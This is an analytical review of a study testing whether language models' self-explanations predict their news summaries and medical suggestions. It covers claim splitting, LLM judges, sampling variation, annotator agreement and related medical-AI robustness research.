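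Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, compared ways of splitting 300 answers to patients' questions into claims. The original FActScore prompt produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, their own method 13.6, and VeriScore 3.9. They then checked the claims from three answers by hand and judged 18.7% of FActScore's claims valid, 71.8% of their own method's, and 90% of VeriScore's. However, VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers. Three answers are too few for precise percentages, and the researchers were evaluating their own method against its competitors. The difference in the number of claims is much better established, since it covers all 300 answers.

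The splits also changed the final scores. When GPT-4o judged whether the claims were true, the same answers scored 32% with the FActScore prompt, 70% with MedScore and 82% with VeriScore. Results from unit-based studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies split text the same way.

One common error was dropping a condition. An answer said that if certain tests were uncommon, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. The FActScore prompt turned this into separate claims, including "The tests are rare" and an unconditional recommendation to see a specialist. In the supplement case, "stop the supplement if the pain returns" could become "stop the supplement", and an output telling the patient to stop immediately would then count as a match. Commands were also a problem, because "take ibuprofen" is neither true nor false. In their prompt, Huang and colleagues instruct the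 model to keep conditions and turn commands into statements.

Newer models may be better at this. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses and recommended next steps from medical responses, among other tasks. A clinician who checked its work found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96 on every task. These results are encouraging because next steps are similar to the suggestions that Limpijankit and colleagues extract. But only one clinician checked the work, and listing recommendations is easier than sorting a whole explanation into symptoms, causes and suggestions.

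### Can models judge matches reliably?

After splitting the text, a judge must decide whether each unit appears in the output. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests a very similar judgment, whether a hospital summary includes the information in a given sentence from a patient's notes. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 81.0% of 300 sentences, while GPT-5-mini agreed with one on 70.7% and with the other on 68.7%. The researchers treat the agreement between clinicians as the practical maximum for a model. But when both clinicians disagreed with GPT-5-mini, an adjudicator sided with the model in 26 of 58 cases, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been the clinicians' mistakes.

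Other studies report higher agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 judgments about whether responses met specific criteria, although all the responses came from one model. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judged whether quotations supported clinical claims. Each pair of raters had a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.86, but the comparison covered only 70 examples.

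A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. As *MAM-AI* (2026) explains, if responses meet most of the criteria, a judge that always answers "met" will agree with physicians most of the time. If 80% of units are present, for example, such a judge is right 80% of the time but never detects a missing one. *MAM-AI* therefore calculates agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and not met. For the same reason, *ClinConsensus* (2026) calculates F1 for each label and averages the two. On 82,500 decisions, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 against two groups of physicians, and a judge trained for the task averaged 0.83.

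Judges do worse on broader questions. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), models' ratings of whether responses were complete correlated only at about 0.12 with clinicians' ratings. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. Whether a piece of advice contains one suggestion is among the easier questions, so atomic units simplify the judge's task, provided the split is correct.

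Judging errors don't always make a low score lower. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of the units that are present but also counts 10% of those that are absent. A true score of 0.90 would become 0.82 (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10), while a true score of 0.50 would stay the same. Equal error rates on summaries and medical advice would therefore make the difference between the two tasks look smaller than it is. Only errors that were more common or more severe in the medical task could exaggerate the difference.

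### The limit set by sampling variation

A score of 1 would sometimes be unattainable even with a perfect split and a perfect judge. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random according to its probability. A different choice early in the text can lead to different content, so the same question from a patient can produce different advice on different runs. People vary in a similar way. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 distinct content units across four 100-word summaries of the same documents, and about 60 across ten.

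Suppose an explanation lists four suggestions, and researchers ask the model the original question ten more times:

| Suggestion in the explanation | Outputs that include it |
|---|---|
| Stop the supplement | 9 of 10 |
| See a cardiologist | 8 of 10 |
| Have an electrocardiogram | 5 of 10 |
| Drink more water | 2 of 10 |

The average score for these invented outputs is:

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.6

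On average, the explanation would miss 40% of its units even if the new patient were identical to the old one. The strict score, which requires all four suggestions in the same output, could be at most 0.2 because only two outputs mention water.

Researchers could estimate this limit without running the model ten times per question. They could generate one additional output for each question, calculate the share of the explanation's units that recur in it, and average that share over many questions. A single pair of outputs provides little information, but the average would show how much the model's advice varies when nothing about the patient changes.

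Limpijankit and colleagues report no such figure, which makes their medical scores harder to interpret. For example, an explanation might score 0.5 on new patients. If its units recur at a rate of 0.6 for the original patient, most of the shortfall would have occurred even without changing the patient. But if they recur at 0.95, the explanation has failed to describe how the model's advice changes from one patient to the next.

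The limit depends on which units the explanation lists. An explanation that mentioned only the supplement and the cardiologist would have a limit of 0.85 instead of 0.6, because those suggestions are more stable. In effect, the repeated outputs would separate content that nearly always appears from content that appears by chance, as human summaries do in the Pyramid method. A model that made this distinction in its explanations would be easier to predict, but its explanations would cover less of what it might recommend.

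The limit is also approximate, because the model may give more consistent advice to the new patient than to the original one. Running each counterfactual several times would show whether it does. Making the model always choose the most probable token would remove most of the variation, but the results might not describe the model as people ordinarily use it. The observer could instead predict *behavior rates*, the share of repeated responses to one prompt that show a named behavior, which would make variation between responses part of the prediction.

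## What did the tests on news summaries and medical suggestions find?

Limpijankit and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries contained more than 80% of what its explanations led an observer to expect, while its medical suggestions contained between 50% and 60%. For three other models, the difference between the two tasks was sometimes much larger and sometimes zero. The team presented these results at the International Natural Language Generation Conference in Hanoi in October 2025.

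### The two experiments

The news articles came from CNN/DM, a widely used collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. The medical questions came from Taiwan e-Hospital, a website where people ask for health advice. The dataset has 86,399 questions and answers in Mandarin, which the researchers translated with Google Translate. They did not score the models' advice against the website's answers, because the study did not test whether the advice was correct.

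The researchers chose the two tasks to contrast a *skill-based* task, summarizing, in which a model works on the text it receives, with a *knowledge-based* task, medical suggestion, in which it draws on facts learned in training. They expected the medical explanations to apply to a narrower range of new inputs, but thought the specific recommendations in these explanations might make them more precise.

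In the first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 chain-of-thought and 15 post-hoc explanations for each task, with three counterfactuals per explanation. Three students per task then checked the atomic units, which required no medical or other specialist knowledge. For each type of explanation, the students all annotated the same three explanations, so that the researchers could measure agreement, and each annotated four more alone. One news annotator did not finish, which is presumably why the news results cover 26 explanations instead of 30.

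In the second experiment, GPT-4 Turbo took over the annotation, and the models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each combination of model, task and explanation type had 50 explanations with five counterfactuals each, for a total of 250 explanation-counterfactual pairs.

### Precision and generality

The students' annotations gave these average scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Task | Explanation type | Generality | Precision |
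|---|---|---|---|
| News summarization | Chain-of-thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summarization | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestion | Chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestion | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Explanations of medical suggestions were narrower than explanations of news summaries, as expected, but also less precise. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the differences between explanation types within a task were not.

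The automatic experiment produced a more varied picture:

| Model and explanation type | News precision | Medical precision | Difference | News generality | Medical generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chain-of-thought | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
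| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, post-hoc | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, post-hoc | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The gap in precision between summaries and medical advice, averaged over the three models, is 0.34 for chain-of-thought explanations and only 0.10 for post-hoc ones. Claude's chain-of-thought explanations scored 0.93 for summaries and 0.48 for medical advice, whereas Llama's post-hoc explanations scored 0.66 for both. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations lead to reliable expectations about summaries but not about medical advice. This conclusion fits the chain-of-thought results well but the post-hoc results much less well.

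Claude scored highest on news summaries with both types of explanation, and Llama scored lowest. On medical advice, Llama's chain-of-thought explanations scored highest, and the three models' post-hoc explanations scored almost the same. So a model that follows its explanations closely in one task may not do so in another. The tests had no baseline without explanations, so we cannot tell how much an explanation helped, even when the score was 0.93.

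The gap in generality varies much less, staying between 0.39 and 0.48 for every model and explanation type. It results partly from the study's design, because the researchers asked for abstract explanations of summaries and for new patients with the same symptoms.

Generality may also depend on how many counterfactuals GPT-4 Turbo writes for each explanation. In a small additional experiment, the researchers raised the number from three to ten and reported no noticeable difference. Yet generality rose by about a fifth in both tasks, from 0.497 to 0.595 for news and from 0.187 to 0.227 for medical advice. Generality is an average over pairs of counterfactuals, so adding pairs should not raise it by itself. The increase may arise because GPT-4 Turbo writes all the counterfactuals for an explanation in one response and can make later ones differ from earlier ones. The news figures come from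 only ten explanations, and the increase is small compared with the gap between the tasks. Still, the first experiment used three counterfactuals per explanation and the second used five, so their generality scores are not strictly comparable.

### Chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations

The two experiments gave opposite results on which type of explanation is more precise for summaries. Post-hoc explanations scored 0.08 higher in the human annotation, while chain-of-thought explanations scored between 0.06 and 0.09 higher for all three models in the automatic experiment. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought prompting suits a skill-based task, but they do not discuss the opposite result in their human evaluation.

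The two results can both be right, because the experiments used different models and the difference in the human annotation was not significant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* provides some support for the automatic result, since chain-of-thought explanations in that study helped a predictor far more than post-hoc ones did. The models there also worked mainly from text they were given, as they answered questions about a passage. However, their answers were short phrases, so the pattern may not hold for summaries.

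For medical advice, post-hoc explanations were more precise than chain-of-thought explanations, by 0.08 in the human annotation experiment and by 0.10 to 0.19 in the automatic one. The prompts could explain this difference. In the chain-of-thought version, the explanation must include several next steps, but the advice that follows only has to be concise. In the post-hoc version, the advice itself must contain several next steps. Advice with more steps has more chances to include the expected ones, so the instructions may matter more than whether the explanation came first.

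### Discarded counterfactuals

In the human evaluation, the researchers report that 74 of 76 news counterfactuals were simulatable, compared with 52 of 90 medical ones. The news total should probably be 78, because their breakdown lists 74 articles with all the units and four with some missing, and 26 explanations with three counterfactuals each also make 78. This correction lowers the share of simulatable news counterfactuals only slightly, from about 97% to 95%.

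Of the 38 medical questions that failed, 37 included 40% to 79% of the required patient details, so GPT-4 Turbo was writing questions about broadly similar patients but leaving out some details.

The automatic experiment lost many more cases. Out of 250 pairs in each setting, these numbers remained:

| Model | News, chain-of-thought | News, post-hoc | Medical, chain-of-thought | Medical, post-hoc |
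|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 173 | 55 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 160 | 193 | 103 | 122 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 172 | 153 | 69 | 110 |

Between 61% and 77% of the news pairs remained, compared with 22% to 49% of the medical pairs. Of the 50 explanations in each setting, 43 to 48 remained for news and 24 to 36 for medical advice.

The news losses are surprising because the students had accepted nearly every article. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the counterfactuals in both experiments, so the difference may be that it annotates more strictly than the students did. The explanations also came from different models, which could account for some of the change. Even slightly stricter annotation would have a large effect, because a single missing unit disqualifies an article. If an annotator finds each of four units 90% of the time instead of 99%, the share of articles that pass falls from about 96% to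 66%. If GPT-4 Turbo is too strict with articles, it may also be too strict with summaries, which would make the automatic precision scores too low.

The losses also make the medical averages less certain. The researchers give no margins of error, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the scores of individual explanations have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is an assumption. The 95% margin of error for an average over n explanations is then:

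margin = 1.96 × 0.3 ÷ √n

This gives about 0.12 for Claude's medical chain-of-thought score, which is based on 24 explanations, and about 0.08 for its news score, which is based on 48. The number of explanations matters more than the number of counterfactuals, because counterfactuals for the same explanation share a list of units and will tend to succeed or fail together.

The margin of error for a difference between two averages is larger than for either average. Claude's chain-of-thought gap of 0.45 would have a margin of about 0.15, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. GPT-4's post-hoc gap of 0.13 would have a margin of about 0.13, so the true gap could be close to zero. Llama's post-hoc gap of zero would have a margin of 0.14, so there could be a modest true difference in either direction.

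The cases the researchers kept are also not a random selection, and a larger sample would not fix this. A new question is more likely to match an explanation that lists two symptoms than one that lists six, so the medical scores probably overrepresent explanations with few patient details. This also complicates comparisons between models and between explanation types. The researchers kept almost twice as many medical chain-of-thought pairs for GPT-4 as for Claude, and they kept more post-hoc than chain-of-thought medical pairs for every model.

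### Errors in splitting explanations

The students also checked how well GPT-4 Turbo had split the explanations into atomic units. It split 25 of 26 news explanations correctly (96%) but only 17 of 30 medical ones (57%). Of the 13 faulty medical splits, eight left something out, four contained a unit that was wrong or in the wrong list, and one had both problems.

Limpijankit and colleagues add that the errors often involved minor details and that GPT-4 Turbo captured the main points. One of their own examples seems more serious. A patient has chest tightness, difficulty breathing, white phlegm and stomach discomfort. The explanation says that anxiety and stress are also affecting the patient's health, and it recommends cognitive behavioral therapy as well as a gastrointestinal examination. GPT-4 Turbo left anxiety and stress out of the patient details, but kept the advice based on them:

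- have a comprehensive gastrointestinal evaluation
- address psychological factors such as anxiety and stress
- consider cognitive behavioral therapy

A new patient with the same physical symptoms but no anxiety would now count as a simulatable counterfactual. If the model sensibly recommended only the gastrointestinal evaluation, precision would be 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. An attentive reader of the original explanation would not have expected the model to recommend therapy for this patient, so the faulty split, not the model's behavior, would cause the low score.

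Some errors raise the score. If GPT-4 Turbo misses a suggestion that the model rarely repeats, precision goes up because the annotator never looks for it. The researchers could have used the students' annotations to compare scores for correctly and incorrectly split explanations, but they do not report this. The 43% error rate makes the medical scores less trustworthy, but without that comparison it is unclear whether they are too high or too low.

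### Agreement between annotators

Agreement among the students averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 for news and 0.74 for medical advice. Agreement between the students and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.61 for news and 0.65 for medical advice. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 Turbo can stand in for human annotators.

People agreed less about news than about medical suggestions, even though the news scores look more convincing. The lowest kappa between any two students, 0.35, was between the two who did most of the news annotation. Much of the difference between the tasks could come from how kappa is calculated. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every answer is "present", and the students found almost every unit in the news articles. For example, if two annotators agree on 88% of their judgments and each marks 90% of units as present, kappa is about 0.33. If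 each marks 70% as present, the same 88% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.71.

The medical figures are a better test of GPT-4 Turbo as an annotator. It agreed with the students less than they agreed with one another. Its kappa with one medical annotator was only 0.54, while agreement among the students ranged from 0.73 to 0.76. The comparison is rough because the students' agreement was measured only on the few explanations they all annotated. GPT-4 Turbo looks usable for annotating medical advice, though somewhat less reliable than a person.

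Limpijankit and colleagues also found that the agreement was statistically significant, but this means only that it was better than chance, which is a low standard for an annotator. They combine the checks on inputs and outputs in a single kappa, so a weakness in one could go unnoticed. A separate kappa for outputs would be especially useful because precision depends on the outputs.

### The check that reached 1.00

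To test the evaluation itself, the researchers included the original explanation in the prompt when generating new outputs, so that the model could follow it directly. Precision reached 1.00. They infer that the medical scores are low because the model does not follow its explanations, rather than because of how the evaluation works.

The check does rule out some faults, because the score would have stayed below 1 if annotators had regularly overlooked suggestions that were present or if some units had been worded so badly that no advice could satisfy them. The result also means that the model can include everything its explanation mentions when given the explanation.

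However, an annotator who marked every unit as present would also have produced a score of 1.00. Detecting that fault requires a test in which the correct score is low. Chen and colleagues ran such a test when they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. An equivalent here would be to remove a known suggestion from a piece of advice and check whether the annotator marks it as absent.

A perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the disagreement among annotators. It suggests that outputs written with the explanation in view repeated it so closely that annotators had little to judge. Advice written without the explanation will contain more paraphrases and partial matches, on which annotators are likely to differ.

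The check also misses splitting errors like the one about anxiety. With the original explanation in the prompt, the model would probably recommend cognitive behavioral therapy to the new patient as well, and the score would be 1.00. Without it, the model would have little reason to mention therapy, and the score would drop even though the fault lay in the split. The model's behavior probably explains a good part of the low medical scores, but the check cannot separate its effect from that of faulty splits, so the inference that behavior alone explains them is too strong.

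### Related studies and the lack of a replication

Limpijankit and colleagues proposed further tests on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and on conversations with several turns. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run these tests with their method or repeated the experiment on newer models or another kind of long text. The code and an anonymized version of the human evaluation data are public, so other researchers could recalculate the scores under different rules before collecting new data.

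In an earlier experiment, described in *Summarization Programs* (2022), three people were given documents and a model's summaries of them, and predicted the program behind each summary, meaning the steps the model used to build it. They did not have to predict what a summary would contain, because they could already read it. The three participants also co-wrote the paper, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary readers.

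Most later studies of simulatability use outputs that are easier to score. Hong and Roth test predictions of answers to follow-up questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the simulator predicts the letter a model will choose in a multiple-choice question. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replicated a different test, ConSim, in which a language model predicts how a classifier will label a text. They found broadly the same ranking of explanation methods with different classifiers and a different simulator. The results on summaries and medical advice have not yet been confirmed in this way.

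*Would this change your answer?* comes closer to testing the difference between news summaries and medical suggestions, because it covers newer models and open-ended prompts. But it scores predictions of individual claims rather than the units of an explanation, so its results can't confirm or refute that difference.

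## Why do explanations predict summaries better than medical suggestions?

Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the difference to summarization being a skill-based task and medical suggestion a knowledge-based one. A model summarizes every article in much the same way, so an explanation of how it summarized one article helps predict how it will summarize another. In medical advice, a small change in the patient's details can lead to very different suggestions. On this account, the medical explanations score poorly because the advice is harder to predict.

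The researchers proposed this account after seeing the results, and had earlier thought that medical explanations might be more precise. The account therefore needs support from other evidence, and the yes/no test by Chen and colleagues provides a little. GPT-4's explanations were more precise on the preference data, where the model compares two replies it is given, than on StrategyQA, where it must recall facts. This difference fits the account, although the tests on the two datasets used different simulators.

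### The chest-pain example

Limpijankit and colleagues illustrate their account with a patient who sometimes has chest pain during exercise. A model might advise this patient to exercise less intensely and warm up thoroughly. If the patient reports the same symptom but adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine pre-workout supplement, the model might instead advise them to stop taking it or take less, because the caffeine is probably causing palpitations.

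The paper doesn't score this example, but its precision is easy to calculate. Suppose the explanation of the first answer lists one patient detail (chest pain during exercise) and two suggestions (exercise less intensely and warm up). The second question contains the patient detail, so it counts as simulatable. The second answer contains neither suggestion, so precision is 0 ÷ 2 = 0.

The model hardly deserves blame for this score, since the supplement is relevant and a model that ignored it would score higher by giving worse advice. The claim that everyone with chest pain during exercise should get the same advice comes from the scoring rule, not the explanation. The rule ignores details the explanation doesn't list, such as the new cat in the earlier example of nasal symptoms. It therefore keeps new patients who have an important extra detail, even though it excludes those who lack a listed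 one. If the patient with the supplement had come first and the explanation had mentioned it, the researchers would have discarded a second patient without the supplement for failing the check.

Still, an explanation such as "Warm up first, unless you have started a new medicine or supplement" would have prevented the wrong expectation. No explanation can list every exception, but it could include the most likely ones.

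Models may not know which new details would change their medical advice. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to explain a prediction by editing the input until the prediction would change, as in "if the patient's blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted low risk". The best models almost always succeeded when they could make large changes. When they had to find the smallest change that would work, they usually changed too little and their prediction stayed the same. Models that misjudge what would change a single prediction will probably also struggle to judge what would change their advice.

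Some advice should be the same for both patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a study of OpenAI's consumer health tool, classes new chest pain on exertion as a reason to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This advice would probably apply with or without the supplement. If the explanation and both answers had included seeing a doctor, precision would have been 1 ÷ 3. So a score of 0 could reflect a real fault if the model left out the one suggestion that suited both patients.

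The example is invented, and the study doesn't report how often new patients had extra details that justified different advice. GPT-4 Turbo could add such details because its instructions only required each new question to contain the symptoms in the explanation. One sample question in those instructions adds that a burning sensation sometimes wakes the patient at night. Only 52 medical counterfactuals passed the check in the human evaluation, so a physician could read them all and mark those that called for different advice.

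### How easily does medical advice change?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also found that models' advice changed dramatically when people mentioned having returned from Saudi Arabia or wrote that a headache had developed "suddenly". Both details can matter to a doctor, since travel makes certain infections more likely and a sudden headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain.

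The ChatGPT Health study gives a measure of this effect. It used two versions of each scenario, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results, vital signs and examination findings. In the four scenarios where the right advice was to monitor the problem at home, the tool gave that advice in 4.7% of responses to the shorter version and 65.6% to the fuller one. Four scenarios are too few for a general estimate, but the difference is very large.

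Changes that should not matter have smaller effects. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more emotional or more hesitant. Physicians and models then made three yes/no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed an in-person visit, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The researchers measured accuracy against the physicians' majority decision on the original case.

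A rewrite could accidentally change something medically important, so they repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. On these cases, individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points after the rewrites. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which Limpijankit and colleagues also tested, 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B. The models may have changed more of their decisions than these figures suggest, because accuracy stays the same if a rewrite corrects one decision and spoils another.

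Earlier work found a similar pattern. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4, with 36 medical students on 800 versions of clinical cases. Changes in gender and style altered the models' decisions more than the students', but the students were more affected when a model had rewritten the case as a conversation or a summary. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) also found that non-clinical changes to patients' messages made models' recommendations inconsistent. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average shift in that study was 7% to 9%.

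Recommendations are easier to shift in borderline cases. The ChatGPT Health study tested the effect of an anchoring statement, a remark that could bias a judgment of how urgent the problem is. When two neighboring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with the statement and 3.3% without it. The statement had no significant effect in clear cases. An explanation that identified a case as borderline would therefore help a reader judge how far to trust a prediction.

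Models sometimes change their medical advice even when the question stays the same. Yun and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about a treatment with either a positive framing ("How effective is X for Y?") or a negative one ("How ineffective is X for Y?"). Another model judged what each answer concluded from the evidence. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. Answers to opposite framings did so 72.0% of the time, so about 24 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement were present without any change in wording.

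This result also weakens the idea that medical answers are hard to predict because they draw on stored knowledge. The models were given the relevant evidence, as they are when they summarize an article, and their conclusions still varied from run to run. Some of the variation may come from errors by the judging model, and the average includes several small models.

These studies support the idea that relevant details can change medical advice sharply. They give less reason to think that irrelevant wording explains much of the low precision. A shift of about four points is small compared with the 40% to 50% of expected suggestions that were missing from GPT-4 Turbo's medical advice in the human evaluation. The comparison is rough, though, because most of the studies measured broad decisions, and a model could consistently recommend seeing a doctor while changing which tests it suggests.

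### Do the explanations mention the right details?

Advice can also seem unpredictable because the explanation omits the details that determined the advice. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how strongly each detail in a medical question influenced a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned that detail. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, with a wide 90% credible interval of 0.18 to 0.77.

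On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a predecessor of the Claude model in the main study, scored −0.27. Its explanations almost always mentioned the patient's vital signs and refusal of further treatment, although both had little influence on its answers. We can't tell from one question how common this is, but it shows that an explanation can sound medically sensible and still emphasize the wrong facts.

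Such an explanation would be a particular problem in the test by Limpijankit and colleagues, because it determines which new patients count. If it lists vital signs but omits a more influential detail, every new patient must have similar vital signs but can differ on that detail. The advice can then change for reasons a reader could not have anticipated. The explanation is at fault here, unlike in the caffeine example, where the decisive fact was new.

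*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that explanations predict summaries better because models understand their own summarizing better than their own medical advice. The researchers had 13 models summarize scientific texts and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, and recorded which information the summaries kept at each length. The models made similar choices from run to run. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between repeated summaries was about 0.80 for trial abstracts and about 0.75 for the other texts.

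But when the researchers asked the models how important each kind of information was, their answers did not reflect the priorities in their summaries. The test did not include news articles, and rating a topic's importance is different from explaining a particular summary. Still, the result suggests that explanations can predict summaries well because models summarize consistently, even if they have little insight into how they do it.

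### What the prompts asked for

The models did not choose by themselves to explain the two tasks differently. Limpijankit and colleagues write that they used instructions and examples to "emphasize this difference in generality and precision across tasks". The published prompts differ in several ways that could affect the scores:

| Part of the procedure | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
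| Explanation | Only abstract themes, with a warning against being too specific | The patient's situation and how it relates to particular next steps |
| Output | A summary | Concise advice; only the post-hoc prompt requires several next steps in it |
| New inputs | Varied articles whose summaries GPT-4 Turbo could confidently guess | Questions containing the symptoms in the explanation |

Abstract units are easier to satisfy than specific ones. In the case of the congested patient, the specific explanation scored 1 ÷ 3 because the nasal washer was the only expected suggestion in the new advice. An abstract explanation of the same original advice might have been "name a possible cause, recommend an examination to confirm it, and suggest something the patient can do at home". The new advice names a possible cause (an allergy) and suggests home treatment, so this explanation would score 2 ÷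 3, double the specific one's score, even though the model's advice is the same.

The chain-of-thought medical prompt requires several next steps in the explanation but only concise advice. A model could follow the prompt by explaining four steps and recommending only the three most important. The explanation would then score 0.75 even on the unaltered patient case.

A post-hoc explanation should largely avoid this problem, because its steps mostly come from advice the model has already given. This could account for some or all of the higher precision of post-hoc medical explanations. If so, the higher precision would be weak evidence that models explain themselves better after answering.

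The sample answers in the prompts are evidence against the idea that medical suggestions leave out steps from the explanation. In both medical examples that the paper prints in full, the suggestion repeats every next step in the explanation. The chain-of-thought and post-hoc prompts use the same two examples with the order reversed, so both prompts contained complete suggestions. The models may have followed these examples and dropped very few steps. The paper doesn't report how many steps the models dropped on the original questions.

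With chain-of-thought prompting, the model also wrote a new explanation for each counterfactual, describing the new patient's situation before giving advice. Suppose the original explanation was that sinusitis called for a culture, and the new one is that an allergy calls for an antihistamine. The new advice could follow the new explanation exactly and still score 0 against the old one, which Limpijankit and colleagues would count as the model not adhering to its explanation.

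For summaries, the old and new explanations are probably more alike. The prompt bans details of the article, and the sample explanations repeatedly mention a few elements, such as the main event, its date, quotes and background. A model that writes nearly the same explanation each time will have nearly the same guidance for each summary. This could have raised the chain-of-thought scores for news, which would fit the results of the automatic experiment but not those of the human annotation experiment. Comparing the old and new explanations would show whether they were more alike for news than for medical advice.

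The instructions for writing new inputs may also have favored news. The news instructions called for articles with guessable summaries, which may have led GPT-4 Turbo to make the expected elements prominent. The medical instructions had no such requirement, so GPT-4 Turbo could write new inputs without checking whether the explanation made the new advice predictable.

All these causes are inferences from the wording of the prompts, and nobody has measured their effects, which could each be small. But most of them would widen the gap between summaries and medical advice, and none depends on the difference between skill and knowledge.

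### Separating the task from the explanation

Even with identical instructions, comparing only two tasks could not show that the difference between skill and knowledge causes the gap. News summaries and medical suggestions also differ in subject, input length and whether the output repeats the source. Testing more articles and patients would measure the gap more accurately, but it would not show which difference causes it.

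A *crossed experiment* would separate the task from the form of the explanation by testing every combination of the two. Researchers in the ChatGPT Health study used this kind of design, presenting each scenario in all 16 combinations of two races, two genders, an anchoring statement or none, and a barrier to getting care or none. Because every combination appeared equally often, they could estimate the effect of one factor without confusing it with the others.

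For explanations, the simplest version has four combinations, of which Limpijankit and colleagues tested two. The table uses the average precision for each task in their human annotation experiment and shows what two extreme accounts predict for the rest:

| Combination | Result | If only the task matters | If only the form of explanation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, abstract explanation | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
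| Summary, specific explanation | Not tested | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Advice, abstract explanation | Not tested | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Advice, specific explanation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The real result would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose specific explanations of summaries scored 0.75 and abstract explanations of advice scored 0.70. The effect of each factor is the average difference it makes across both levels of the other:

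effect of task = [(0.85 − 0.70) + (0.75 − 0.55)] ÷ 2 = 0.175

effect of form = [(0.85 − 0.75) + (0.70 − 0.55)] ÷ 2 = 0.125

The two effects add up to the original gap of 0.30. With these invented numbers, the task would account for a little over half of it.

One article in the prompts reports that the French footballer Bafetimbi Gomis collapsed during a match at Tottenham, left the pitch conscious and later said he was feeling well. Under the abstract explanation in the prompt, a summary should include the key event, surprising details, quotes and related earlier events. A more specific explanation might be that when a player collapses during a match, the summary should include who it was, whether he left the pitch conscious and how he felt afterwards. This explanation would apply to far fewer articles, but it might predict their summaries very well, because those facts would be central to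 any article that contained them. Making explanations more specific may therefore reduce precision less for summaries than for medical advice.

The new inputs need to be the same for both explanations. If each explanation had its own inputs, the abstract one would get varied articles and the specific one would get only articles about collapsing players, so a difference in precision could come from the articles. Researchers could use only new inputs that fit both explanations. They could also ask for the explanations in separate conversations after the model has written its output, so that neither explanation affects the output or the other explanation. They could then score both explanations against a single new output for each input.

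The chain-of-thought version needs an additional control, a score on the original input. Annotators would check how many of the explanation's units appear in the output that the model wrote immediately afterwards. This requires no new outputs. Combined with a second output for the original patient, which measures variation between runs, it would divide the missing units by cause. Here is an example with invented scores:

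| Output | Precision | Likely reason for the additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original advice | 0.80 | The model left out steps that it had just explained |
| New advice to the same patient | 0.65 | Advice varies between runs |
| Advice to a new patient | 0.50 | The patient's details changed |

In this example, only 0.15 of the 0.50 shortfall comes from changing the patient, which is the part the skill-and-knowledge account is meant to explain. If the original advice scored close to 1, the worry about concise suggestions would disappear.

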